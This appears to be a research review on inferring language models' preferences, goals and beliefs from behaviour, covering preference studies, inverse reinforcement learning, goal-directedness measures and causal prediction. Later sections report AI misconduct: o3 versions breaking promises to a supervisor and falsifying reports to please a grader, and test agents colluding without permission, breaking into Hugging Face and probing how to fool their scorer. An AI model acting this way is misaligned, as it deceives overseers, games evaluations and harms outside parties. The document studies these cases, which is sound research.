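In the questions about kayaks, ladders and deletion, nothing happened after the model answered. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks involved the same amount of text, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This difference was larger for more capable models.

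In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. All 20 avoided questions from people who would probably not welcome an honest answer. Wang and colleagues also let the models write about anything they liked, then created questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every type that people had asked on Quora. The topics models chose freely therefore predicted which questions they preferred, which is good evidence that their preferences extend to new cases.

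More capable models were also less likely to rank three questions in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A (a correlation of −0.67), which supports the earlier finding about model size. But for a set of professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 after Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured one position.

Making a language model do the task it chooses gives it a reason to choose carefully only if it already cares which task it does, just as paying people for honest reports works only if they want the money. But we can still learn from its choices which work it will take on if we let it choose.

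### Do preferred outcomes make models work harder?

*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, another forum post, reports that models ranked the lives of people from sub-Saharan Africa well above those of people from Western Europe. A ranking like this would be much more worrying if it affected how well a model did its work.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this directly. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked each model to write a competition entry, which was an essay, a grant proposal abstract, a technical incident report or a translation. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of people from a given country. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking,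 and in the other, from the bottom third. Three language models that had not seen the prompts judged which entry was better.

Excluding ties, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could have done better, because work written after an appeal for extra effort won 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their work beat work done for no stated cause only 40.5% of the time.

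Slama and colleagues tested whether models' preferences affected several kinds of behaviour. When a user asked which of two organisations to give money to, the models' advice closely followed their own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models were also more likely to refuse to advise when they ranked the organisations low. But on a reading test in which correct answers would earn money for an organisation, two models did better for organisations they preferred, one did worse and two showed no clear effect. The differences were less than one percentage point. Preferences had no significant effect on longer tasks with tools, although the experiment was too small to detect a weak one.

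In games with payoffs, models' choices also differ from what their answers to direct questions would predict. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two for the final round of several games and finds that they differ most consistently in the amount of money the model itself received.

The table below shows which of the four properties each study tested. A dash means that the study did not test it.

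| Study | Consistency within a format | Stability under rewording | Extension to new cases | Power to motivate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Circles below 1% in the largest models | High, but only two models reported | Top-ranked answer given to over 60% of open questions by the largest models | – |
| Autenrieth | 99.78% of triples without a circle | – | – | – |
| Yamin and colleagues | Inferred costs match 61–82% of decisions | Costs change when the prompt includes a probability | Mixed success predicting the effect of new instructions | – |
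| Ajayi and colleagues | Better step chosen 97.3% of the time | – | No reversals in 59.5% of cases | – |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | – | – | 5 of 48 combinations coherent | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Fewer circles in more capable models | – | Free writing predicts choice of questions | Only over which task the model does |
| Slama and colleagues | – | Two response formats agree | Donation advice follows preferences | Effects on accuracy small and mixed |
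| Zhou and Ackerman | 94.4% of held-back choices predicted | – | – | No effect on quality found |

### In defence of the utilities

People's stated preferences often differ from their behaviour too, as Wang and colleagues note. Someone may sincerely prefer exercising to watching television and still watch television every evening. We don't usually conclude that such a person has no preferences, so a similar gap in a language model shouldn't be enough to conclude that the model has none.

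A null result for one incentive also doesn't rule out an effect from others. In three of Zhou and Ackerman's four domains, even the low-ranked outcomes saved lives. A translator who prefers one charity to another might work equally hard for both. The models may also respond to incentives that the experiment didn't offer, such as a high score from a grader, which the next section discusses.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may hide the effects of their preferences. A model trained to do every task as well as possible has little room to do better for a cause it favours. Its preferences should matter most when being helpful doesn't determine what to do, as when a user asks which charity to support. This fits the strong effect on advice and the weak effect on accuracy. But asking which charity deserves a donation is very similar to asking which one the model prefers,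 and that similarity could explain the strong effect equally well.

A researcher could separate these explanations by giving an agent a task with two equally good solutions. For example, the agent might have to order paper from one of two suppliers that offer the same price and delivery time but donate to different causes. Nobody would ask the agent about the causes, and both choices would be equally helpful. If it kept choosing the supplier that supports the cause it ranks higher, even when the researcher swapped the suppliers' causes, its ranking would be guiding its actions. If the causes made no difference to its choices, it would be much less plausible that helpfulness hides its preferences.

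## When does behaviour show that a system pursues a goal, and which goal?

The experiment with two suppliers would start from a ranking and check whether an agent acts on it. More often, an observer sees only what an agent does and has to infer its goal. The observer can get this wrong even in a simple video game. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when the researchers moved the coin, it often ran past it. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the right-hand end" predicted the same behaviour throughout training, so nobody could have told which was right by watching the agent train.

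Researchers can't yet predict in general which of several such goals an agent will pursue in a new setting. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments to look for patterns.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Computer scientists usually describe a goal with a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the policy, a rule for what to do in each state, that collects the most reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward counts for 90% of its value if it is one step away and 81% if it is two steps away. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, works backwards from an observed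 policy to a reward function that would make that policy the best one.

Ng and Russell pointed out that a constant reward fits any behaviour. If every action earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, unless the agent can make the task last longer. They therefore favoured rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives a definite answer, but the preference for wide margins comes from the researcher and is not evidence about the agent.

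Rewards that do vary leave room as well. In 1999 Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada proved that adding a certain kind of term to a reward never changes which policies are optimal. Let *R*(*s*, *s*′) be the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′, and let Φ assign any number we like, called a potential, to each state. The new reward is

*R*′(*s*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The agent gains a state's potential when it enters that state and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole journey, these gains and losses cancel except for an amount that depends only on where the agent started.

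Suppose a delivery robot can drive from its depot straight to a customer or go through a warehouse first. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 10 at the warehouse and 0 at the depot and the customer.

| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to warehouse | −1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 8 |
| Warehouse to customer | 8 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −2 |
| Depot to customer | 5 | 0 | 5 |

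Going through the warehouse is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 under the original reward and 8 + 0.9 × (−2) = 6.2 under the new one. The direct route is worth 5 under both rewards, so the robot goes through the warehouse in either case.

The two rewards suggest very different motives. Under the original, the robot puts up with the warehouse for the sake of the delivery. Under the new one, it seems to like being in the warehouse and dislike delivering from there. Even so, the new reward would give the robot no more reason to go to the warehouse and stay there if it could, because the added term also applies to staying. The term is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 per step, with a discounted total of −9. Driving to the warehouse and staying forever is therefore worth 8 − 9 = −1, the same as under the original reward.

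### What more environments can settle

Moving the coin showed which goal the game-playing agent was pursuing, and changing an agent's environment can reveal its goals more generally. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved in 2016 that a researcher who can choose which states the agent's actions lead to, and who sees it act optimally each time, needs surprisingly few experiments to recover its rewards. The experiments don't determine the unit or zero point of the reward scale, which are matters of convention, as they are for temperature in °C.

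Their result concerns rewards attached to states. If rewards can also attach to moves between states, behaviour cannot rule out an added potential in any environment. The robot that does not settle in the warehouse is an example.

In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which ambiguities about a system's goal different kinds of data leave, and when those ambiguities matter. Suppose a machine releases a spare part half the time when a robot presses its button. One robot values getting a part at 10 and getting nothing at 0. Another values having pressed the button at 5, whether or not a part comes out. Both expect 5 from pressing, so they behave alike. If someone repairs the machine so that it works 90% of the time, pressing is worth 9 to the first robot and still 5 to the second, so only the second would choose an alternative worth 7. Someone who only wants to copy the robots' behaviour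 at the old machine can ignore the difference in what they value.

These experiments also take the agent's beliefs for granted. A robot that drives to where its charger used to be may want to be in that place, or it may want the charger and not know that the charger has moved.

### Goals or mistakes?

Most methods also assume that an agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Suppose a chess program keeps losing its queen. It may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how hard it is to rule out the second explanation. They divided an explanation into a reward function and a planner, which is a full account of how the agent turns rewards into actions, including its mistakes. An explanation fits if the planner, applied to the reward, yields the agent's policy. At least three explanations always do:

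- The agent is perfectly rational, and the only thing it finds rewarding is following this policy.
- The agent always picks the worst option by its own standards, and the only thing it finds unrewarding is following this policy.
- The agent finds everything equally rewarding, and its planner produces this policy regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help if simplicity means having a short computer program. Running an explanation's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three explanations above is only a few lines longer than that program, so "It wants to win but overlooks attacks on its queen" can't be much simpler than they are. It is probably longer, because it also has to specify which moves are mistakes.

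Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem either. An agent that has a reward of −*R* and always picks the worst option by that reward behaves exactly like a rational agent with a reward of *R* in every environment.

Competence can be measured separately. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first tests what a model can do in controlled tasks, then compares its behaviour on a larger task with the best it could achieve with those abilities. If the chess program spots every threat to its queen when we set it puzzles, but ignores the same threats in a game, an inability to spot them is an unlikely explanation. This still assumes that the program tried its best at the puzzles, which is an assumption about its goals.

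### Agents and devices

So far, we have assumed that the system has some goal. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a way to test that assumption by comparing two kinds of hypothesis. The system is either an agent, which has a goal and chooses actions that promote it, apart from occasional random ones, or a device, which just maps inputs to outputs. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each, given the system's behaviour.

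In a simplified version, a robot starts in the middle of a room and a researcher puts its charger by one of the four walls. If the robot is an agent, its goal is to reach one of ten objects in the room, including the charger, and each object is equally likely to be the goal. If it is a device, it follows a table that lists a direction for each of the charger's four positions, and all 4⁴ = 256 possible tables are equally likely. Suppose that we initially consider the robot equally likely to be an agent or a device, and that an agent with any of the other nine goals would not go to the charger. The robot goes to the charger every time.

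| Charger positions tried | Probability of this behaviour for an agent | Probability for a device | Odds that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1/4 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 1/10 | 1/16 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/64 | 6.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 1/10 | 1/256 | 25.6 to 1 |

After one trial, the robot is more likely to be a device following a table than a system pursuing a goal. But one goal is enough to predict all the later trials, while the table needs a new entry for each, so every new position quadruples the odds that the robot is pursuing that goal.

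The odds depend on which devices we consider. The one-line rule "move towards the charger's light" predicts all four trials as well as the goal does. The researcher could distinguish the two by putting a low barrier in front of the charger. A robot that follows the light will push against the barrier, while one that has the goal of reaching the charger should go round it.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. Xu and Rivera measure how much more likely a policy is to result from picking a random reward function and solving for a good policy than from picking a policy at random. In small artificial environments, the best clue that a policy pursued a reward was that it kept the agent in place less often.

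### A scale of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a scale. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), builds on Dennett's intentional stance and compares two ways of predicting a system's choices. One treats all options as equally likely. The other assumes that the system pursues a given utility function with some level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, this means that it chooses each option with a probability proportional to

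exp(β × the option's expected utility).

With β = 0 the predicted choice is random, and with a very large β it is almost always the best option. The researcher uses the β that best predicts the system's choices. MEG is the average log probability that this prediction assigns to the system's actual choices, minus the same average for random guessing.

Suppose a system chooses between outcomes A and B, with utilities of 1 and 0, and picks A 90% of the time. The best β is ln 9, or about 2.2, because it makes the predicted probability of A exactly 90%. This gives

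MEG = 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.33 + 0.69 ≈ 0.37 nats,

where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. A system that picks A 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always picks A scores 0.69, and one that picks it half the time scores 0. We can read these scores as amounts of evidence. Ten choices at 0.37 nats each add up to 3.7 nats, which typically makes the goal about 40 times likelier, relative to random choice, than it was before.

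Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because β halves. A system that picks A only 10% of the time also scores 0.37, since β can be negative. MEG therefore doesn't distinguish a system that pursues A so incompetently that it ends up avoiding it from one that wants to avoid it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

The score also depends on what we count as an outcome. A language model that picks the first option 90% of the time, whatever the options are, scores 0.37 for the goal of picking the first option. If A and B alternate in first place, the model picks each half the time and scores zero for the goal of getting A. At the extreme, any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed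 a language model is towards its own text. They recommend measuring goals by their effects on something outside the system's actions.

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG on simulated agents in a grid with a cliff along one side. When the agents made more random moves, their scores fell towards zero, as they should. In a second experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four, while keeping the agent's policy optimal. The agent's score for the goal of reaching the target fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying. But when a computer searched for the utility function that gave the highest score, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so assuming that it wanted to reach those particular squares predicted its moves better than assuming the goal it was really optimising.

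MEG also does not reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, it will score at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the outcome. For example, if a student can get into medical school only by passing an exam, their behaviour will score at least as high for the goal of passing as for the goal of getting in.

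### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They use MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse that runs towards some cheese. Does it want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still come if the cheese were mozzarella, or if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat? We can always divide a goal more finely, and a formal measure covers only the goals that somebody thought to include.

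A mouse's goal is harder to infer from its behaviour when there is a second mouse. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing to mislead its rival. To interpret the move, we need to know what each mouse thinks the other will do, and what each thinks the other thinks, and the calculations soon become impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone. They recommend putting AI agents in realistic simulations and observing which patterns of behaviour emerge.

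They have some sympathy with the reply that such measures can be useful even if their assumptions are only rough. But there is a stronger defence of the measures. The speed of a train depends on what we measure it against, yet everyone who measures it against the track should get the same answer. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the choices, the outcomes and the alternative explanations should calculate the same MEG. Many of the questions about the mouse also have answers. For example, we can test whether any cheese will do by offering the mouse mozzarella.

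The argument does show that the claim "it pursues this goal" is incomplete until we say which other goals we have ruled out. The four trials with the charger are good evidence that the robot wants to reach the charger rather than one of the other nine objects, but they provide no evidence about whether another charger would satisfy it. Some alternatives, such as the two rewards for the delivery robot, can't be distinguished by any behaviour.

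### Teaching a model that its grader and its users disagree

Developers of language models face a version of the coin problem. They want a model to do what its users need, but reinforcement learning rewards it for getting high scores from an automated grader. As long as the grader rewards good work, a model whose goal is to do good work will behave the same way as one whose goal is to get a high score.

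*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives examples of each without the other. A program that learned to spin a boat in a video game was hacking its reward, although it had no concept of a reward. A model that decides not to rig a test because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward, although it does what its designers wanted.

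Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through further training rather than telling it in the prompt what the grader likes. A model told this in the prompt may not believe it, or may suspect a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want to see. For each claim they wanted a model to believe, they used about 4,600 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, written as if the claim were true. The documents described what people and graders prefer, but not how AI models behave, so that the model could not simply imitate behaviour described in them.

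Their first attempts failed because some models had been trained to please a particular party, such as the developer, and when these models learned that a different party preferred a certain style of code, they often inferred that the party they were trained to please would like it too. A model that changes its style after learning what the grader likes may therefore still be trying to please its users.

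So Højmark and colleagues gave the two parties opposite preferences. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

(rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them) − (rate when users favour them).

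A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues used log-odds instead of rates, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified which party each specially trained model was trying to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that did not include safety training. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while their preferences between other parties changed much less. The clearest results came from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

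| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the grader rewarded finishing, by a factor of about two for the early version and nearly 70 for the late version. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that training had made the model more honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, reports that the late version's behaviour also depended more on the grader in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

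This is good evidence about which goal guided the late version, because changing one belief redirected its behaviour. It also comes about as close as anyone has to the robot experiments above. The main weakness is that the documents may have changed more than the intended belief. In the early version, for example, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general. The difference between the columns is therefore more informative than either column alone.

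The experiment also does not show why the model wanted the grader's approval. It might have valued approval for its own sake, or sought it to avoid changes to its weights so that it could pursue some other goal later. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

Not every model trained in this way behaves like o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This counts against assuming that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers, but it does not refute the result for o3, because the two models differ in many ways.

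### Which goals does training favour?

We can use theories of training to decide which goals to take seriously before we look at a model's behaviour, much as Orseau and colleagues gave each possible goal a starting probability. Teun van der Weij and colleagues present one such theory, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

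A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks. If there are ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has about 100 chances to earn a reward, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards has 1,000. With 100 kinds, each trick has only about ten chances, but the general strategy still has 1,000. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, reached the same conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking eventually came to dominate if training was varied enough, even when it was very rare at the start.

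A model that seeks reward only as a means to some hidden long-term goal would also have a strategy that works everywhere. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests why such a model may be less likely than one that seeks reward for its own sake. It needs extra reasoning to check whether seeking reward still serves its long-term goal. During training the answer is always yes, so the reasoning makes no difference to what the model does and may disappear. This argument is only about probability, and Højmark and colleagues' experiment could not distinguish the two kinds of model.

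### What did the agents that attacked Hugging Face want?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when many of them began to communicate without permission and hundreds broke into Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal solutions.

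The agents' beliefs explain this. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents soon found another way to produce the answers, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their records and disqualify anyone who had not followed the rules. So they tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI was not using this check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

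The familiar goal of a high score explains the agents' days of pointless effort only if we also attribute to them a false belief about how the scoring worked. An observer who assumed that they understood the scoring would have to find some other goal to explain the effort.

But the agents might also have wanted to understand the scorer for its own sake, and this is hard to rule out. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem implies that if the agents thought they could get a high score only by understanding the scorer, their behaviour would be at least as strong evidence for the goal of understanding it as for the goal of scoring highly. To tell the two goals apart, we need situations in which understanding the scorer no longer leads to a higher score, or in which a high score doesn't require understanding it.

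A third possible goal was to help the other agents. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances. However, the recruiters looked for agents that had little time left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose, which weakens this as evidence of generosity. An agent that gave up a working solution to help others would be stronger evidence. One of OpenAI's researchers noted that the company had trained agents to work together in some settings, so the agents may have been cooperating out of habit.

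The table sets out what each goal predicts if we change the situation.

| Change | Agent that wants a high score for itself | Agent that wants to know how the scorer works | Agent that wants the others to score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score is certain to be the maximum | Stops investigating | Keeps investigating | Keeps investigating and shares the results |
| It receives a full description of the scorer at the start | Uses it to raise its score | Has nothing left to investigate | Passes it on |
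| It can investigate the scorer only after all grading has finished | Doesn't bother | Investigates | Doesn't bother |
| It must choose between a better score and a look at the scorer's code, which it can't share | Takes the score | Looks at the code | Doesn't mind which |

One of the main organisers of the July attack hoped it would let them change their own task, and seemed to lose interest after finding no connection between the two. This suggests that the organiser saw the attack as a means to an end. The group's overall activity also dropped after the attack failed to reveal anything useful about the scorer. But many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, had stopped running at about the same time, probably because something outside their control shut them down, so we can infer little from the drop about what they wanted.

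Even the experiments in the table would need careful interpretation. An agent that doubts the promise of a maximum score may keep investigating to be safe. Researchers could try to make the agent believe the promise by using synthetic documents, as Højmark and colleagues did. If learning about graders usually led to higher scores in training, an agent may also have come to want this knowledge for its own sake, and so keep investigating when it can't improve its score. That would still count as wanting to know how the scorer works, even though the desire began as a means to a high score.

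Nobody has reported running these experiments. Most of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues could not run, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Wijk and colleagues therefore had to infer motives mainly from the agents' written reasoning and messages. There was so much text that they relied on other AI agents to read it, and these often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. According to the news site The Decoder, METR says that a thorough investigation would require running the models involved in similar situations. Ideally, researchers would also remove parts of the training data to find out which parts produced the behaviour.

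## How far can attributed beliefs predict behaviour in new situations?

Even if someone ran those experiments and established what OpenAI's agents wanted, predicting what they would do next would also require knowing what they believed. Beliefs about cause and effect are the most useful here, because an agent chooses an action for the results it expects. When Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's decisions about patients from its stated probabilities, they varied the wording and subject of the questions, but not the underlying causal relationships. A medical system in use may encounter patients taking a drug that was not in use when it was trained, and its choices will then depend on what it believes the drug does.

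Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer could predict such a system, and begin with assumptions that favour the observer. The observer knows the system's utility function, so the reward ambiguity from the previous section doesn't arise. The system always picks the option with the highest expected utility. It is also "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of its actions are exactly right in the environment where it trained. The observer has unlimited data on what followed each action there. Even so, the observer may be unable to predict what the system will do after a single change to the environment.

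### One record, two world models

A structural causal model describes a situation with a list of variables and, for each variable, an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables and unmeasured factors. In a simple medical model, unmeasured factors such as fitness determine a patient's blood pressure. Treatment, blood pressure and the unmeasured factors determine whether the patient recovers.

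An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. If every patient takes a drug that guarantees healthy blood pressure, the equation for blood pressure becomes "healthy", however unfit the patient is. This differs from selecting patients whose blood pressure was already healthy, since they may be fitter than the rest.

In Bellot and colleagues' example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, with the goal of helping as many patients as possible recover. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart. The table gives two world models that the system might have. Each cell shows first whether the patient would recover with treatment 0, then whether the patient would recover with treatment 1.

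| Type of patient | Blood pressure in training | Recovery in training (0 / 1) | Blood pressure fixed, model A (0 / 1) | Blood pressure fixed, model B (0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | unhealthy | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | unhealthy | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | healthy | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | unhealthy | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
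| Recovery rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

The two models make the same predictions in training, where a system with either model would prefer treatment 1. Once the drug fixes everyone's blood pressure, a system with model A still prefers treatment 1, while one with model B switches to treatment 0.

The training data do not necessarily favour model A. Among patients whose blood pressure was healthy without the drug, everyone recovered with treatment 1 and only half did with treatment 0, but the system may believe that patients who need the drug respond differently.

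### Worst cases and best cases

The observer can at least work out a range for the success rate the system expects from each treatment. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already healthy, and all of them recover with treatment 1. The system may believe anything about the other 60%, from none recovering to all of them, so the rate it expects for treatment 1 must be between 40% and 100%. With treatment 0, half of the first group recover, so the range is 20% to 80%.

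The system could believe that the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, or that the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Because both figures are negative, the observer cannot tell which treatment the system considers worse. The data still narrow the range of possible advantages, because without them both figures would be −1.

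Bellot and colleagues' first theorem covers any intervention that fixes some of the variables. The observer can rule out an option exactly when its best case is worse than the worst case for some other option. Otherwise, some world model that fits all the data makes the option at least as good as any alternative.

Prediction succeeds when the "new" situation was already common in training. Suppose that 70% of patients had healthy blood pressure and that, as before, treatment 1 cured all of them and treatment 0 cured half. Treatment 1 would then succeed in at least 70% of cases. Treatment 0 would succeed in at most 65%, even if it cured all the other patients (35% + 30%), so the observer could rule it out. With these recovery rates, the observer could do so only if more than two thirds of patients had healthy blood pressure. If treatment doesn't affect blood pressure and no more than half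 of the patients had healthy blood pressure, the observer could never rule out either treatment, even if one cured all of those patients and the other cured none.

How well an observer can predict the system's behaviour also depends on how precise the system's information about the change is. If the system is told only that something about blood pressure is different, Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any option, whatever the training data. More information helps a little. If the system is also told that 90% of the new patients have healthy blood pressure, the worst case for treatment 1's advantage among those patients is about −0.55, though for treatment 0's advantage it is still −1.

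The ranges widen under weaker assumptions. If the system's beliefs about its training environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, −0.4 and −0.8 become about −0.55 and −0.88. The system might also have learned to pursue its own idea of recovery. If that idea agrees with ours in at least 90% of the cases we count as recoveries, the figures are −0.64 and −0.82. If we know of no link between the two ideas, both figures return to −1.

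### What success in many situations reveals

Other theorems, several by the same researchers, seem to support the opposite conclusion. These theorems show that an observer can reconstruct a world model from the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent.

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) extends Savage's approach to cover causal beliefs, starting from an agent's preferences among interventions. An agent who believes that a drug makes blood pressure healthy should be indifferent between giving the drug and giving it while also fixing blood pressure at "healthy", because it expects the extra step to change nothing. If the agent's preferences satisfy five axioms, they yield a causal model, a probability for each setting of the outside factors and a utility function. But an agent who doesn't care about blood pressure would also be indifferent, so its preferences would fit several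 causal models. Like Savage's theorem, this one requires the agent to rank a huge range of options.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use an agent's record of good decisions instead of the ranking. They show that in almost all environments, an observer can use these decisions to recover the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences the outcome. The agent must decide well after every "local" intervention, which changes a variable without reference to the others, and after random mixtures of such interventions. The result also assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function and that the agent knows what has changed. The agent's decision must affect the outcome but not the rest of the environment, and the best decision must depend on what the environment is like. The recovery is exact if the agent's decisions are optimal.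 If they fall slightly short, the errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

The method is to find the point where the agent's choice changes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the theorem with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 works for patients with a hidden condition, and treatment 0 works for everyone else. Suppose 80% of patients have the condition. The researcher then removes it from a random share of patients and tells the agent the share. An optimal agent switches to treatment 0 when the share passes 37.5%, because at that point half of patients still have the condition (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). An observer who sees where the agent switches can calculate the 80% without measuring the condition.

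Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment the same and vary the agent's goals. They assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, whose rules don't change and in which it can get from any state to any other. The agent does not choose at random, and for every goal with up to *n* steps its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If an action has a probability *p* of leading to a certain state, an observer can estimate *p* from the agent's choices with an error of at most

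√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as having a door open at most 60 times in 100 attempts or more than 60 times, and then repeats the choice with different thresholds. If the agent picks "more than" for thresholds up to 69 and "at most" from 70, its choices imply a probability of about 0.7 that the door opens on each attempt. For *p* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an error in this estimate below 0.07 if the agent is competent at goals of 101 steps, and below 0.007 if it is competent at goals of 10,001 steps.

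But even an optimal agent may reveal nothing about these probabilities if it pursues only immediate results. To pick the better of two buttons, it only needs to know which one works more often, not how often each works.

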